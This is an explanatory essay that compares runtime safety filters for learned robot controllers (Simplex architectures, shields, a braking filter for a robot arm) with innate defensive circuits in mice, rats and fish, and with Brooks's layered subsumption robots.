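# Reflex layers, shields and Simplex controllers compared with innate defense

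## What do a reflex and a safety filter have in common?

An innate defense is a protective response that an animal gives to certain stimuli without having learned it, such as fleeing from a shadow overhead. A safety filter is an engineered component that checks what a machine's main controller proposes to do and can block or replace the action. Although the two belong to different fields, neuroscience and control engineering, in both a fairly simple mechanism interrupts more elaborate behavior when a particular kind of danger appears. Engineers now put such filters beside AI systems trained from data, and the reflex is a natural comparison, though how closely the two match depends on the details.

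### A mouse and a robot arm

Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put mice one at a time into a box about half a meter square, with a monitor for a ceiling and an opaque nest in one corner. After ten quiet minutes, a black disc appeared directly above the mouse and grew from 2 to 20 degrees of visual angle in a quarter of a second. This display, called a looming stimulus, imitates something approaching fast from the air. Most of the ten mice fled to the nest, three of them in under 250 milliseconds, before the disc had reached its full size. The others froze. The response needed no practice, since it came on the first exposure. It was also selective. A growing white disc, a shrinking bright disc and a disc that dimmed without growing triggered no flight within the first second, and the growing black disc caused no escapes when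 it came from a monitor under the floor.

The robot case comes from a simulation in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022). A six-jointed arm learned to reach target positions at a table where a simulated person, animated from motion-capture recordings, walked up and did a job with a wrench. Five times a second, the trained component chose the next joint positions to aim for. A separate program ran 250 times a second. It worked out all the space the person could occupy before the arm could brake to a full stop, assuming that no human joint moves faster than 2 meters per second, and checked whether the arm's path crossed that space. The arm carried on if the path was clear and otherwise followed a braking path that the program had already checked.

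The arm had a safety-critical collision in about 20 percent of episodes without the braking program and in none with it. With the program, the person walked into an arm that was already standing still in about a tenth of episodes, which the design allows. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) notes that factories usually protect people more crudely, by surrounding the robot with a light curtain and stopping it when anything crosses the curtain.

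### The vocabulary

A controller uses information about a system's current state to choose the next command to its motors. Machine learning researchers call much the same thing a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each state. Reinforcement learning is a way to get a policy by trial and error, and the result is called a learned policy. The learner acts, receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. In Thumm and Althoff's experiment, the reward was 0 for reaching the target and −1 for every other step, so the arm did best by arriving quickly.

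Engineers usually divide a safety filter into three parts, and *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) and *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) give nearly the same list. A monitor scores the proposed action, a fallback policy supplies a safe alternative, and an intervention scheme decides which of them reaches the motors. Write x for the state, u for the proposed action, Δ for the monitor's score and π_s for the fallback. The simplest intervention scheme is then:

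action sent to the motors = u if Δ(x, u) ≥ 0, and π_s(x) otherwise.

Replacing the proposed action u with π_s(x) is an override, and the fallback is whatever takes over afterward. For the arm, the fallback is the braking path. Some filters instead change the proposed action only as much as safety requires.

A monitor has to intervene before an accident becomes unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on such designs, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The monitor must therefore test whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after the proposed action. The states from which the fallback can keep the system safe form the recoverable region.

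If the system starts in the recoverable region, it never leaves, whatever the learned policy proposes. This guarantee follows by induction, because any action that passes the monitor keeps the system in the region, and so does the fallback, by the definition of the region. Two families of design rely on this reasoning. In the Simplex architecture, a simple verified controller takes over from a complex one. Shields are filters that engineers compute for a reinforcement learner from a formal specification and a model of its surroundings.

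A reflex or safety filter can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm by overriding when there is no danger, or miss a threat by failing to override when there is. False alarms have drawbacks. According to *A simple threat-detection strategy in mice*, fleeing uses energy, and hiding takes time away from foraging and searching for mates. Strictly speaking, every flight in Yilmaz and Meister's box was a false alarm, because there was no hawk. The braking program is designed to allow false alarms. It stops the arm for any movement the person could make within the speed limit, even though the person will make very few of them. In exchange, it has no misses as long as its assumptions are true.

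### Why engineers keep the filter separate

One alternative is to train the policy itself to be safe. Thumm and Althoff added a large penalty for collisions to the reward of the unprotected arm, but they report that it did not improve training. Even if the penalty had worked, we would still need a way to know that it had.

Engineers call answering that question verification, which means determining whether a system meets its requirements. Hobbs and colleagues cite commercial aviation as a strict case, where the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure is about one in a billion flight hours. That is roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying, so test flights alone will not show that a system meets the threshold.

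Testing also has a more basic limit. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, a test covers one input, whereas a formal proof covers every input in a specified region. For a network f, a region X and a required property ψ, the verifier must show that ψ(f(x)) holds for all x in X. In practice, it searches for a counterexample and proves the property by showing that none exists.

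For neural networks this search is very hard. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete in general, so every known method can become impractically slow as the network grows. It adds that existing verifiers handle only relatively small networks, far below the size of a modern foundation model (a large network pretrained for general use). Researchers have worked on this for years and hold an annual competition to measure progress, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still describe neural network verification as "an open problem" in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

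"Comes to a full stop before these two volumes overlap" is easier to specify in terms of camera pixels and joint angles than "never injures anyone." *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore recommends focusing verification on components whose correctness has an explicit specification, and it concludes that assuring a whole system does not require completely verifying the foundation model inside it.

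The main case for a separate filter is that it doesn't depend on how the main controller works. The braking program needs some geometry, a speed limit and a model of how the arm brakes, and one check took half a millisecond on average on a laptop. Hobbs and colleagues note that this kind of safety verification gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change the main controller. The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

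The argument's proponents acknowledge its limits. Hobbs and colleagues think some confidence in the main controller is still necessary when there is a filter. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists what a filter needs besides correct mathematics: fresh estimates of the state with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can physically carry out, and a fallback for when the filter's own computation fails. The arm's filter, for instance, needs a reliable measurement of where the person is. With a bad sensor, it would be unsafe even if its program were small and easy to verify.

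### Five questions

A mouse and a braking program have few parts in common, so a comparison needs questions that apply to both.

1. What triggers the override? For the arm it is a computed overlap between two volumes of space. For the mouse it is a visual pattern that often goes with danger, within narrow limits: Yilmaz and Meister varied the expansion speed from 0.35 to 350 degrees per second and saw flights within a second only at 35.

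2. What response follows? The arm can only brake. The mouse has at least two responses, and the proportions vary. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, animals ran for shelter in 42 of 56 trials with an overhead disc and froze in 6.

3. Which component has the last word? Every command to the arm passes through the braking program, an arrangement known here as the no-bypass rule. The answer differs in subsumption, a style of robot control built from parallel behavior layers, where higher layers can suppress lower ones. In the mouse a midbrain circuit can start an escape, but *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* reviews evidence that escape is flexible and under cognitive control, which is a reason to be careful with the word "reflex". The experiment in *Economic and social modulations of innate decision-making in mice* sets up the conflict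 directly, with a looming disc that appears just as a mouse approaches a reward.

4. Who can change the rule? The 2-meters-per-second limit in the braking program comes from a published safety standard, and engineers can replace it. The learned policy cannot. Mice, on the other hand, can revise their own response: Lenzi, Cossell and colleagues (2022), in *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice*, found that the animals rapidly learn that looming discs are harmless and stop fleeing from them.

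5. What evidence supports it? Behind the arm's filter stands a proof from stated assumptions, plus a set of simulated episodes. Behind the mouse's flight stand counts of what mice did, and those depend on circumstances. Yilmaz and Meister moved their laboratory partway through the work. The mice housed at Harvard fled every time, while some of those housed at Caltech froze, and the authors suspect the housing conditions.

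### Three strengths of analogy

Someone who says that a safety filter is like a reflex could mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that both exist to prevent harm. A stronger claim is that they have a similar structure, in which one part detects the danger, another supplies the response, and a connection lets that response displace whatever the rest of the system was doing. The strongest claim is that the same kind of reason supports believing that each will work next time.

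Two safety mechanisms can have the same purpose but different structures. The collision penalty that Thumm and Althoff tried had the same purpose as their braking program, but it had no monitor or fallback and could not override anything. It only changed the rewards from which the policy learned. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) counts a safety barrier as independent of the policy only if the barrier can act without relying on the learned policy, as a mechanical limit or a safety-rated stop can. By that test, a policy's learned caution is not an independent barrier.

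A monitor and a fallback do not by themselves give grounds for trust. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) report preliminary simulations of a small racing car on tracks with sharper corners than its learned policy had trained on. The policy alone crashed in 45 of 60 laps, and with a filter it crashed in none. They then lowered the track's friction from 1.05 to 0.6 without updating the model inside the filter. The policy alone now crashed in every lap, and with the filter in its more permissive setting it crashed in 10 of 60. The monitor and fallback were still acting, but the filter's safety proof no longer applied because its assumption about friction was now false. A more cautious setting still completed all 60 laps on the slippery track, but the proof no longer applied to that setting either, so its record was the only remaining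 reason to trust it.

A track record is a reason to trust that a mechanism will keep working in conditions like those it has already faced, while a proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including untried ones, but no others. Arguing that a fixed filter deserves trust because evolution has kept fixed defenses in animals therefore requires the strongest kind of similarity between the filter and those defenses, and a shared purpose is not enough.

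## How do brainstem circuits start an escape without learned evaluation?

Vertebrates have protective circuits at several levels of the nervous system. The spinal cord pulls a limb away from painful contact. Above it, the hindbrain produces startle, and above that, the midbrain organizes flight and freezing. None of these circuits requires the animal to learn about danger first, but they differ greatly in speed and in the range of responses they can produce.

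### Withdrawal and startle

A person who steps on a tack lifts the foot before thinking about it. Pain-sensitive nerve endings in the skin send a signal to the spinal cord, where short connecting neurons pass it to the motor neurons of the muscles that bend the leg. Other connections relax the muscles that would straighten it. After a painful shock near the ankle, the leg muscles contract in roughly a tenth of a second. The pathway works without the brain, but it responds only after something has touched the skin.

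A startle can begin earlier, because a sudden loud sound is enough to set it off. *Celsr3 drives development and connectivity of the acoustic startle hindbrain circuit* describes the startle in people as a blink and a contraction of muscles in the face and neck. In small prey animals, an intense stimulus can set off a fast escape. Neuroscientists understand this escape best in fish, where it depends on the Mauthner cells, a pair of unusually large neurons in the hindbrain, one on each side.

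Each Mauthner cell receives signals from the ear, from the lateral line (sensors along the fish's body that detect movement in the water) and from the optic tectum, a midbrain structure that detects visual threats. The cell's output fiber, or axon, crosses to the other side of the body and runs the length of the spinal cord. According to *Principles Governing Locomotion in Vertebrates*, a single electrical impulse, or spike, in one of the two cells usually triggers the escape. *The archerfish predictive C-start* describes how a spike from the left cell travels down the right side of the fish and makes the trunk muscles there contract almost simultaneously. The body bends sharply to the right, forming the C shape that gives the C-start its name.

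Movement starts within milliseconds of the threat being detected, according to *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*. The movement itself is also brief. In frog tadpoles, which also have Mauthner cells, the entire C-start takes 30 to 40 milliseconds, according to measurements cited in *Knockdown of NeuroD2 leads to seizure-like behavior, brain neuronal hyperactivity*. The escape is fast but predictable, and some predators exploit that predictability.

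Once a Mauthner cell fires, the escape response is all or nothing, but other neurons can make the cell more or less likely to fire. In larval zebrafish, spiral fiber neurons respond to startling stimuli and excite the Mauthner cell on the opposite side. Destroying these neurons made fast C-starts rarer, and activating them artificially made fast C-starts more common.

Fish can also startle without working Mauthner cells, but researchers disagree about how much speed they lose. *Survival and Axonal Outgrowth of the Mauthner Cell Following Spinal Cord Crush* notes that goldfish with damaged Mauthner cells startle after a longer delay. *The archerfish predictive C-start* cites several experiments in which at least some of the C-starts that remained without the cells were just as quick and powerful, and it reports an argument that a few milliseconds would make no difference to survival. Some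 species have no Mauthner cells, and *Development of the Acoustically Evoked Behavioral Response in Larval Plainfin Midshipman Fish* says that they often startle much later and without the characteristic bend.

Zebrafish also make slower escapes, using a different group of hindbrain neurons. *Prepontine non-giant neurons drive flexible escape behavior in zebrafish* reports that when a startling stimulus was combined with a stationary spot of light, the spot influenced the direction of the slower escapes but not of the fast ones. The spot had been visible for several seconds before the startling stimulus, so the time a signal takes to travel from the eye does not explain the difference. Combining the two kinds of information may take time that only the slower escapes allow.

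Mammals have no Mauthner cells, but they have similar giant neurons in the hindbrain's caudal pontine reticular nucleus. The strength of a mammal's startle depends on how many of these neurons fire and how fast. In rats, the leg muscles respond about 8 milliseconds after a loud noise.

### From a shadow to a flight

Flight from an overhead shadow is much slower than startle. The quickest mice in Yilmaz and Meister's experiment started to flee in just under a quarter of a second, and a mouse can take more than a second. The circuit lies mainly in two midbrain structures, the superior colliculus (the mammalian version of the optic tectum) and the periaqueductal gray, which organizes flight, freezing and other defensive actions. Much of the detail comes from Tiago Branco's laboratory at University College London, which published its account of the mouse circuit in 2018.

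1. Cells in the retina detect a dark, expanding shape and send signals to the superior colliculus.
2. Excitatory neurons in the colliculus's deep layers become more active as the threat becomes more conspicuous. They also excite one another, which amplifies the activity and makes it last.
3. These neurons connect directly to excitatory neurons in the dorsal (upper) part of the periaqueductal gray. The connection is weak and often fails to transmit, so a little activity in the colliculus has no effect.
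4. If the activity is strong and sustained enough, the neurons in the periaqueductal gray fire and the mouse runs. The more active they are, the faster it goes.

The laboratory recorded from the two structures in freely moving mice, using a fluorescent protein that brightens when a neuron is active and a miniature microscope mounted on the mouse's head. Activity in the colliculus tracked how conspicuous the threat was and predicted whether the mouse would flee. Activity in the dorsal periaqueductal gray appeared only when the mouse fled. It rose during six escapes but not during six ordinary runs at about the same speed, so it did not simply reflect running.

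A typical escape-related neuron in the periaqueductal gray responded on only 28 percent of trials, and a typical one in the colliculus on 35 percent. Escape was still reliable, which suggests that it depends on the combined activity of many neurons.

*Prefrontal control of superior colliculus modulates innate escape behavior following adversity* reports electrical recordings of 1,395 units, most of them probably single neurons, in the colliculus of 31 mice. Of the units that responded when a mouse suddenly accelerated, 87 percent changed their firing before the movement began. This timing also fits the proposed sequence, but it does not prove that the colliculus helps to start the escape.

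To test for cause, Branco's laboratory used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that an experimenter can switch them on or off through an optical fiber. When the researchers switched off the excitatory neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray of six mice, a threat made the mice freeze instead of flee, so they had evidently still detected it. When the researchers switched off the corresponding neurons in the colliculus of nine mice, the mice showed no defensive response at all in 62 percent of trials and took about 1.4 seconds on average to respond in the rest.

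Light pulses that activated the neurons in either the colliculus or the periaqueductal gray made mice flee when there was no threat. Three control mice, whose neurons carried only a fluorescent marker, did not run any faster when the light came on. In another three mice, stimulating the colliculus no longer made them flee once the researchers had silenced the periaqueductal gray, which places the periaqueductal gray downstream of the colliculus.

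To test the connection itself, the researchers gave the colliculus neurons an engineered receptor that let a drug weaken their output, then delivered the drug only where those neurons meet the periaqueductal gray. The drug cut transmission by 71 percent in slices of brain tissue and blocked flight from the looming disc in three living mice. Doubling the strength or frequency of the light pulses to the colliculus did not restore flight. Three mice is a small sample, but the recordings, silencing, stimulation and this block all point to the same route.

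### The threshold model

The laboratory also varied the contrast of the disc from 25 to 98 percent. With a fainter disc, mice fled less often, took longer to start and ran more slowly. They behaved much the same in the first and second halves of the trials, so they do not seem to have learned these differences during the experiment.

A model with a single threshold can account for all three effects. In a simplified form, it is:

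dx/dt = g·s(t) − x/τ + noise

flight starts when x ≥ θ

Here x is the threat level, or the accumulated evidence of danger, and dx/dt is how fast it changes. The stimulus has strength s(t) at time t, and the gain g determines how much it adds to x. The time constant τ determines how quickly x decays without a stimulus. The threshold is θ, and the further x rises above it, the more vigorously the mouse runs. Because of the noise, the same disc can trigger flight on one trial and not on the next.

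Suppose that the stimulus is constant, the threat level starts at zero and there is no noise. The threat level then climbs toward a ceiling of A = g·s·τ. If the ceiling is below the threshold, the mouse never flees. If it is above the threshold, the time until flight is

t = τ · ln(A / (A − θ)).

A stimulus whose ceiling is twice the threshold triggers flight after about 0.7τ. If the ceiling is only 10 percent above the threshold, flight takes about 2.4τ to start. A faint disc therefore triggers flight later as well as less often, without a separate rule for timing. *Economic and social modulations of innate decision-making in mice* uses a more elaborate model of this kind to describe how threat, reward and vigilance together affect a mouse's decision.

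The weak connection between the colliculus and the periaqueductal gray provides part of the threshold for escape. *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape* (Stempel, Evans and colleagues, 2024) found that inhibitory neurons inside the periaqueductal gray provide another part. In slices of mouse brain, these neurons fired about five times a second and kept firing when the researchers blocked their inputs, while 39 of 42 excitatory neurons were essentially silent. The inhibitory neurons connected to 85 percent of the excitatory neurons tested, so they steadily inhibit the cells that start flight.

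Stempel and colleagues then used light to control the inhibitory neurons. Activating them as a threat appeared reduced the probability of escape from 88 to 13 percent, but the same light pulses had no effect if they ended just as the threat began. Switching the neurons off during a faint, weakly threatening stimulus raised the probability from 28 to 78 percent. In the model, activating the neurons corresponds to raising θ and switching them off corresponds to lowering it, while the stimulus stays the same.

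The same neurons help to end the flight. In recordings from eight mice, one group became less active around when escape began, while another became gradually more active and peaked when the mouse stopped. Activating the inhibitory neurons mid-escape often made the mouse stop before it reached the shelter. Switching them off made it overshoot, raising the average escape distance from about 50 to 69 centimeters. Neither manipulation changed the mice's average speed while exploring. A safety filter likewise needs a rule for ending an override as well as for starting one.

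### What survives without the forebrain

The forebrain includes the cerebral cortex and the amygdala, which is important for learned fear. If a mouse takes a second to flee, signals have plenty of time to reach the forebrain and come back, so we cannot tell from the response time whether the forebrain takes part. To find out, researchers have to remove or silence the forebrain and see what the animal can still do.

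The oldest experiments used surgery to disconnect parts of the nervous system. After surgeons separate the spinal cord from the brain, an animal's leg can still withdraw from a pinch, but the animal cannot get up and walk away. Rats still startle at loud noises after surgeons disconnect the forebrain from the brainstem. These results show that withdrawal and startle do not need the forebrain, but they give little evidence about whether fleeing to a shelter does.

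In 1928, the physiologist Philip Bard described cats whose cerebral hemispheres he had removed. They could still arch their backs, hiss, bare their claws and lash out, but the slightest touch could provoke them, and they did not direct their anger at anything in particular. The full display depended on the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the forebrain, because only fragments remained when Bard cut the brain behind it. A cat can therefore produce a coordinated defensive display without its cortex, but these experiments do not show that the brainstem can organize one alone.

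Surgery also damages a lot of tissue. Branco's laboratory used a more selective method, injecting muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences nearby neurons. The researchers silenced the visual cortex in four mice and the amygdala in four. These mice still fled from looming discs, with at most a small drop in frequency, but they ran less vigorously. Injecting muscimol into the colliculus of ten mice or the dorsal periaqueductal gray of seven abolished flight.

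Four mice are too few to rule out a modest effect on how often they flee, and the rest of the forebrain was still working. But silencing either midbrain structure stopped the mice from fleeing, while silencing the visual cortex or the amygdala mostly slowed their escape. These two forebrain areas can evidently strengthen the response but are not needed to start it.

### Flight, freezing and attack

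Innate defense differs from a simple reflex in that it can produce freezing as well as flight. Mice with a silenced periaqueductal gray froze instead of fleeing when a threat appeared, so blocking one defense can leave another intact. The response also depends on how the threat moves. Laboratory mice tend to freeze when a disc glides across the ceiling like a cruising bird and to flee when it looms like an attacking one.

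The periaqueductal gray can also produce several movements by itself. *Evidence That the Periaqueductal Gray Matter Mediates the Facilitation of Panic-Like Reactions* lists the behaviors researchers look for when they electrically stimulate its dorsal part in rats. These include trotting, galloping, leaping toward the edge of the enclosure, and a tense, statue-like immobility that sometimes lasts the full 30 seconds of stimulation.

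An animal's choice of defense depends strongly on how far away the threat is. The psychologists Robert and Caroline Blanchard studied this by approaching wild rats and recording how they reacted. *The ecology of human fear* summarizes the results as no defensive behavior when the threat is distant, freezing when it is at an intermediate distance, and an explosive attack when it is very close. A wild rat tends to run from an approaching person if it has an escape route, while a cornered rat freezes and then screams and leaps at the person as they come within reach.

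A distant predator may not have noticed a motionless rat, but freezing is of little use once the predator is close enough to strike. Mice also adjust their response to the situation, and usually freeze if there is no refuge or if it is too far away.

*Efficacy of Chronic Antidepressant Treatments in a New Model of Extreme Anxiety* notes that wild rodents tend to flee, while laboratory-bred rats tend to freeze. Results from laboratory rats may therefore understate how readily their wild relatives flee.

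The Blanchards' rats had intact brains, so their behavior does not show that the brainstem alone chose the response. The forebrain seems to be involved when the threat is learned. In *A corticostriatal circuit mediates the switching of defensive responses*, mice heard two sounds in sequence before a foot shock. They froze most often early in the first sound and fled more often as the shock approached. As the title indicates, this switch depends on a circuit linking the cortex with the striatum, another part of the forebrain. The midbrain can produce several defenses and does some of the selecting, but other parts of the brain can influence which one the animal uses.

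### What "innate" means for these circuits

An innate response is one an animal has without learning it. A mouse flees from a looming disc the first time it sees one, and even human infants react defensively to dark, expanding shapes. Innate responses can differ between animals. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Decides to Flee or Freeze* reports a comparison of forest and open-field deer mice. When the forest mice escaped from a threat overhead, their dorsal periaqueductal gray produced an immediate signal to run. The researchers saw no such signal in the open-field mice, and they attribute the difference to evolution.

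Some innate responses depend on circuits outside the brainstem. Rodents can recognize certain chemicals given off by other species without having learned to, through a pathway that includes the amygdala. The midbrain circuit can also take part in responses to learned threats. After Branco's laboratory had repeatedly shown mice a high-contrast disc in one part of an enclosure, the mice sometimes fled from that area when no disc was present. Activity in the colliculus began to predict these flights about two seconds before they started.

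Flight "bypasses learned evaluation" only in the sense that it can start without it. A mouse can start to flee from a looming disc without any experience of discs, and while its visual cortex or amygdala is silent. In an intact mouse, however, experience can suppress or strengthen the response, and memory helps to aim it. *How the brain calculates a quick escape* (Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, 2022) reports that mice tried to escape in the wrong direction when researchers blocked the connection to the colliculus from the retrosplenial cortex, which stores information about places.

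The midbrain circuit also differs from the robot arm's braking program, which checks each proposed movement. In the mouse, a shadow overhead raises the threat level, and none of the known steps between the retina and the periaqueductal gray checks whether the mouse's next planned movement would be dangerous.

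## How does subsumption control work, and does rat defense resemble it?

A rat's innate defenses come in levels, from withdrawal controlled by the spinal cord to flight controlled by the midbrain. In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a mobile robot whose control program also came in levels, a design he called a subsumption architecture. Three psychologists at the University of Sheffield later argued that the rat's defense system is organized in much the same way.

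### Brooks's layers

Most mobile robots of the time turned sensor readings into a model of the world, made a plan from the model and then carried out the plan. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes two problems with this approach. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready, and if one step had an unexpected result, the robot might carry out the remaining steps in the wrong circumstances.

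Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the program by behavior instead. He listed eight levels of competence, numbered 0 to 7. Level 0 is avoiding contact with objects, level 1 is wandering without hitting anything, and level 2 is exploring places that look reachable. Level 3 is building a map, and level 7 is reasoning about how objects behave. When he wrote the paper, Brooks had finished levels 0 and 1, and level 2 was running with a sonar-based substitute for its unfinished vision system.

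The order of construction is part of the design. Brooks built level 0 as a complete control system, debugged it thoroughly and then left it unchanged. He added level 1 on top of it, then level 2 on top of that. A higher layer cannot run the robot by itself because it relies on the ones below, but the lower layers still form a working controller if all the layers above them are removed.

Each layer consists of small modules that run in parallel and exchange messages over fixed connections, which Brooks calls wires. The modules have no shared memory, no central controller and no central model of the world. A higher layer can read messages in the layers below it and interfere with them in two ways. Suppression replaces a message on its way into a module and blocks the usual source for a set time. Inhibition blocks a message on its way out of a module without replacing it. In either case, the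 lower layer keeps running and does not detect the interference.

### A robot meets an obstacle

Brooks's robot was about 17 inches across and had a ring of twelve sonars. Its level 0 had two tactics. A module called Collide stopped the robot if something was directly ahead. Another, Runaway, treated each nearby object as if it were pushing the robot away, and moved the robot in the direction of the total push when that push was large enough.

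Level 1 adds Wander, which picks a new heading every ten seconds or so, and Avoid, which adjusts the heading to steer around obstacles. In a simplified form, Avoid calculates:

R = h − Σ nᵢ / dᵢ²

Here h is a pull in the desired direction, nᵢ is an arrow of length 1 pointing at object i, and dᵢ is the distance to that object in suitable units. The robot moves in the direction of R unless R is very small. Because the distance is squared, an object half as far away pushes four times as hard.

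Level 2 looks for a long stretch of free space and uses a path planner to get there. Suppose it has chosen the far end of a room and a person then steps into the robot's path.

1. The path planner sends Avoid a heading toward the target. This message suppresses the random headings from Wander.
2. Avoid combines the heading with the push from nearby objects and sends the result to the module that turns the robot. This message suppresses any command from Runaway.
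3. The robot turns and then rolls forward. Any new heading that arrives during the movement is lost.
4. The person steps directly in front of the robot. Collide sends a halt message, and the robot stops.
5. The person now adds to the push, so Avoid calculates a heading that bends around them. The path planner tracks how far the robot has moved and keeps supplying headings until it is close to the target.

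In Brooks's trials, the robot made detours around people who walked in front of it and still reached its original target. A sonar error could cause more trouble by placing the target behind a wall. If h, the pull toward the target, has length 1, a single object straight ahead pushes back with a force of 1/4 at a distance of 2. At a distance of 1 the push equals the pull, so their sum, R, is zero and the robot stands still. The robot did get stuck like this, until a level 2 module detected that it had been idle for a few seconds and started a search for another target.

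If level 2 breaks down and sends nothing, its last suppression runs out, Wander's headings reach Avoid again, and the robot goes back to wandering without hitting things. If level 1 also stops sending, Runaway's commands get through, and the robot behaves as it did when Brooks ran level 0 alone. It finds a large empty space and stays there until something approaches. Two people could herd it through doorways or between rows of disk drives.

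The tests were limited. The physical robot ran for a few hours in a laboratory and a machine room without a collision, but Brooks notes that the moving obstacles had deliberately moved slowly, and that a fast object or a very cluttered room might cause a crash. He tested the layers by adding them one at a time and did not break one during a run. The closest he came to testing the loss of the top layer was a simulation in which the robot ran out of targets and returned to wandering.

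### Jackson's older idea

The neurologist John Hughlings Jackson had proposed a layered nervous system a century earlier, in an 1884 lecture. *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates* (Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney, 1999) uses his account to connect Brooks's robots with the brain. Jackson divided the nervous system into lowest, middle and highest centers. Higher centers were less automatic and easier to modify. Each center dealt with the same movements as the one below it, but in more complex combinations.

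Jackson thought evolution had kept the lower centers intact and added higher ones that suppress them. Damage to a higher center, which he called dissolution, would therefore return control to the next level down, much as Brooks's robot returns to wandering.

Surgical experiments broadly support this prediction. As surgeons remove more of the brain from the top down, animals lose complete behaviors first, then single actions such as walking, and keep the simplest movements longest. Behavior develops in the opposite order, from simple to complex. Young rats respond reflexively to sights, sounds and tastes several days before they can learn responses to them.

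These results are evidence that the brain has layers, but they don't show that evolution added the layers one by one. Prescott and colleagues point out that layering might simply be an efficient and robust design, and that brain systems may develop in the order they do partly because they need to start up in a workable sequence.

### How well does the rat match?

The Sheffield group first made the comparison in a workshop paper, *Layered control architectures in natural and artificial systems* (Prescott and Redgrave, 1996), which called the rat's defense system "closely analogous" to subsumption. The 1999 paper makes the more cautious claim that the two share many interesting characteristics. It lists six correspondences, some much better supported than others.

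**Increasing competence** has the best support. Higher levels of the rat's defense system can anticipate danger better than lower ones. The amygdala, which is above the midbrain, lets an animal respond to a harmless signal that has come to predict harm. The lower responses survive damage to the higher levels, which fits later experiments that silenced parts of the mouse forebrain. But the surviving responses are not always normal. Bard's cats became far too easy to provoke, whereas level 0 of Brooks's robot works as before when the layers above it stop producing output.

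Control in the rat's defense system is distributed. Each level has its own sensory input and its own route to the muscles, and the levels work in parallel. Prescott and colleagues find that each level still makes a distinct contribution, so they reject the possibility that the higher levels have taken over so completely that the lower ones hardly matter. The evidence for distributed control is fairly good, although many kinds of controller besides subsumption have parts that work in parallel.

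Subsumption divides control by behavior, and some findings about the rat's brain fit that pattern well. The rat's superior colliculus has one pathway for turning toward things and another for avoiding them, and frogs have a similar division. In the periaqueductal gray, two neighboring groups of neurons support different defenses. One group supports backing away, and the other supports running or jumping forward. The idea that separate visual filters in the colliculus trigger these two defenses was still a hypothesis in 1999. However, much of the brain's circuitry serves several behaviors at once.

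**Subsumption-like signals between levels.** The paper describes four ways higher levels affect lower ones: they can coordinate several reflexes, substitute for the usual trigger, inhibit a response or change its strength. For example, a learned fear signal can set off defenses that normally need a painful or threatening stimulus. Output from the amygdala can also make a startle much larger, and the frontal cortex appears to suppress some learned fears.

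Good evidence shows that these influences exist, but it is less clear that they amount to subsumption. A frightened rat's amygdala amplifies the startle response without replacing it. Prescott and colleagues reply that a robot's higher layer could do the same by replacing a fixed number that sets the strength of the response. If that counts as subsumption, almost any effect of one brain region on another could count too, so finding such an effect tells us little about whether the brain works like Brooks's robot in particular.

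Prescott and Redgrave said the analogy would be weaker if higher levels could "fiddle around" with the internal workings of lower ones. They thought this did not happen in the rat's defense system, although it might elsewhere in its brain.

**Separate senses and no central model.** The evidence that rat defense shares these features is mixed. The 1999 paper says only that the brainstem probably uses the senses as fairly independent triggers. A faint sight and a faint sound from the same place make a stronger trigger together than either does alone, but this effect disappears when experimenters temporarily inactivate part of the cortex. The lower levels therefore do not seem to combine the two senses fully by themselves. But the result also means that the cortex affects how the midbrain responds to its own sensory input, so the levels are less sharply separated than in the robot.

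**Construction one layer at a time** is the weakest of the six. Every living class of vertebrates has the same main brain divisions, and this plan is at least 400 million years old. No surviving series of animals has one layer, then two, then three. Prescott and colleagues suggest that the defense levels may have evolved in a loosely incremental way before the first vertebrates, but they call accounts of that period largely speculative.

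The case for layers is much stronger than the case for subsumption specifically. The 1999 paper mentions several other layered robot designs that also have similarities to the vertebrate brain. It concentrates on Brooks's because it was the best known and most widely copied, and does not test which design fits the rat best.

### Where the brain differs

Brooks did not present subsumption as a biological model. Prescott and colleagues report that he called his layer-by-layer method a crude analogy for evolution and warned against letting biology set the direction of artificial intelligence, although he expected robot designers to learn something from animals.

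Evolution changed old layers as it added new ones, whereas Brooks's rule is to finalize each layer before adding the next. Sometimes small changes to old circuits produced new behavior. For instance, the spinal circuits that drive swimming in fish probably became the circuits for stepping in animals with limbs through simple changes in how their parts are linked and timed. But cell groups also grew or moved, new cell types appeared, and connections disappeared or spread into new areas. Brooks's stricter rule makes the lower layers easier to test, because they stay the same after an engineer has tested them.

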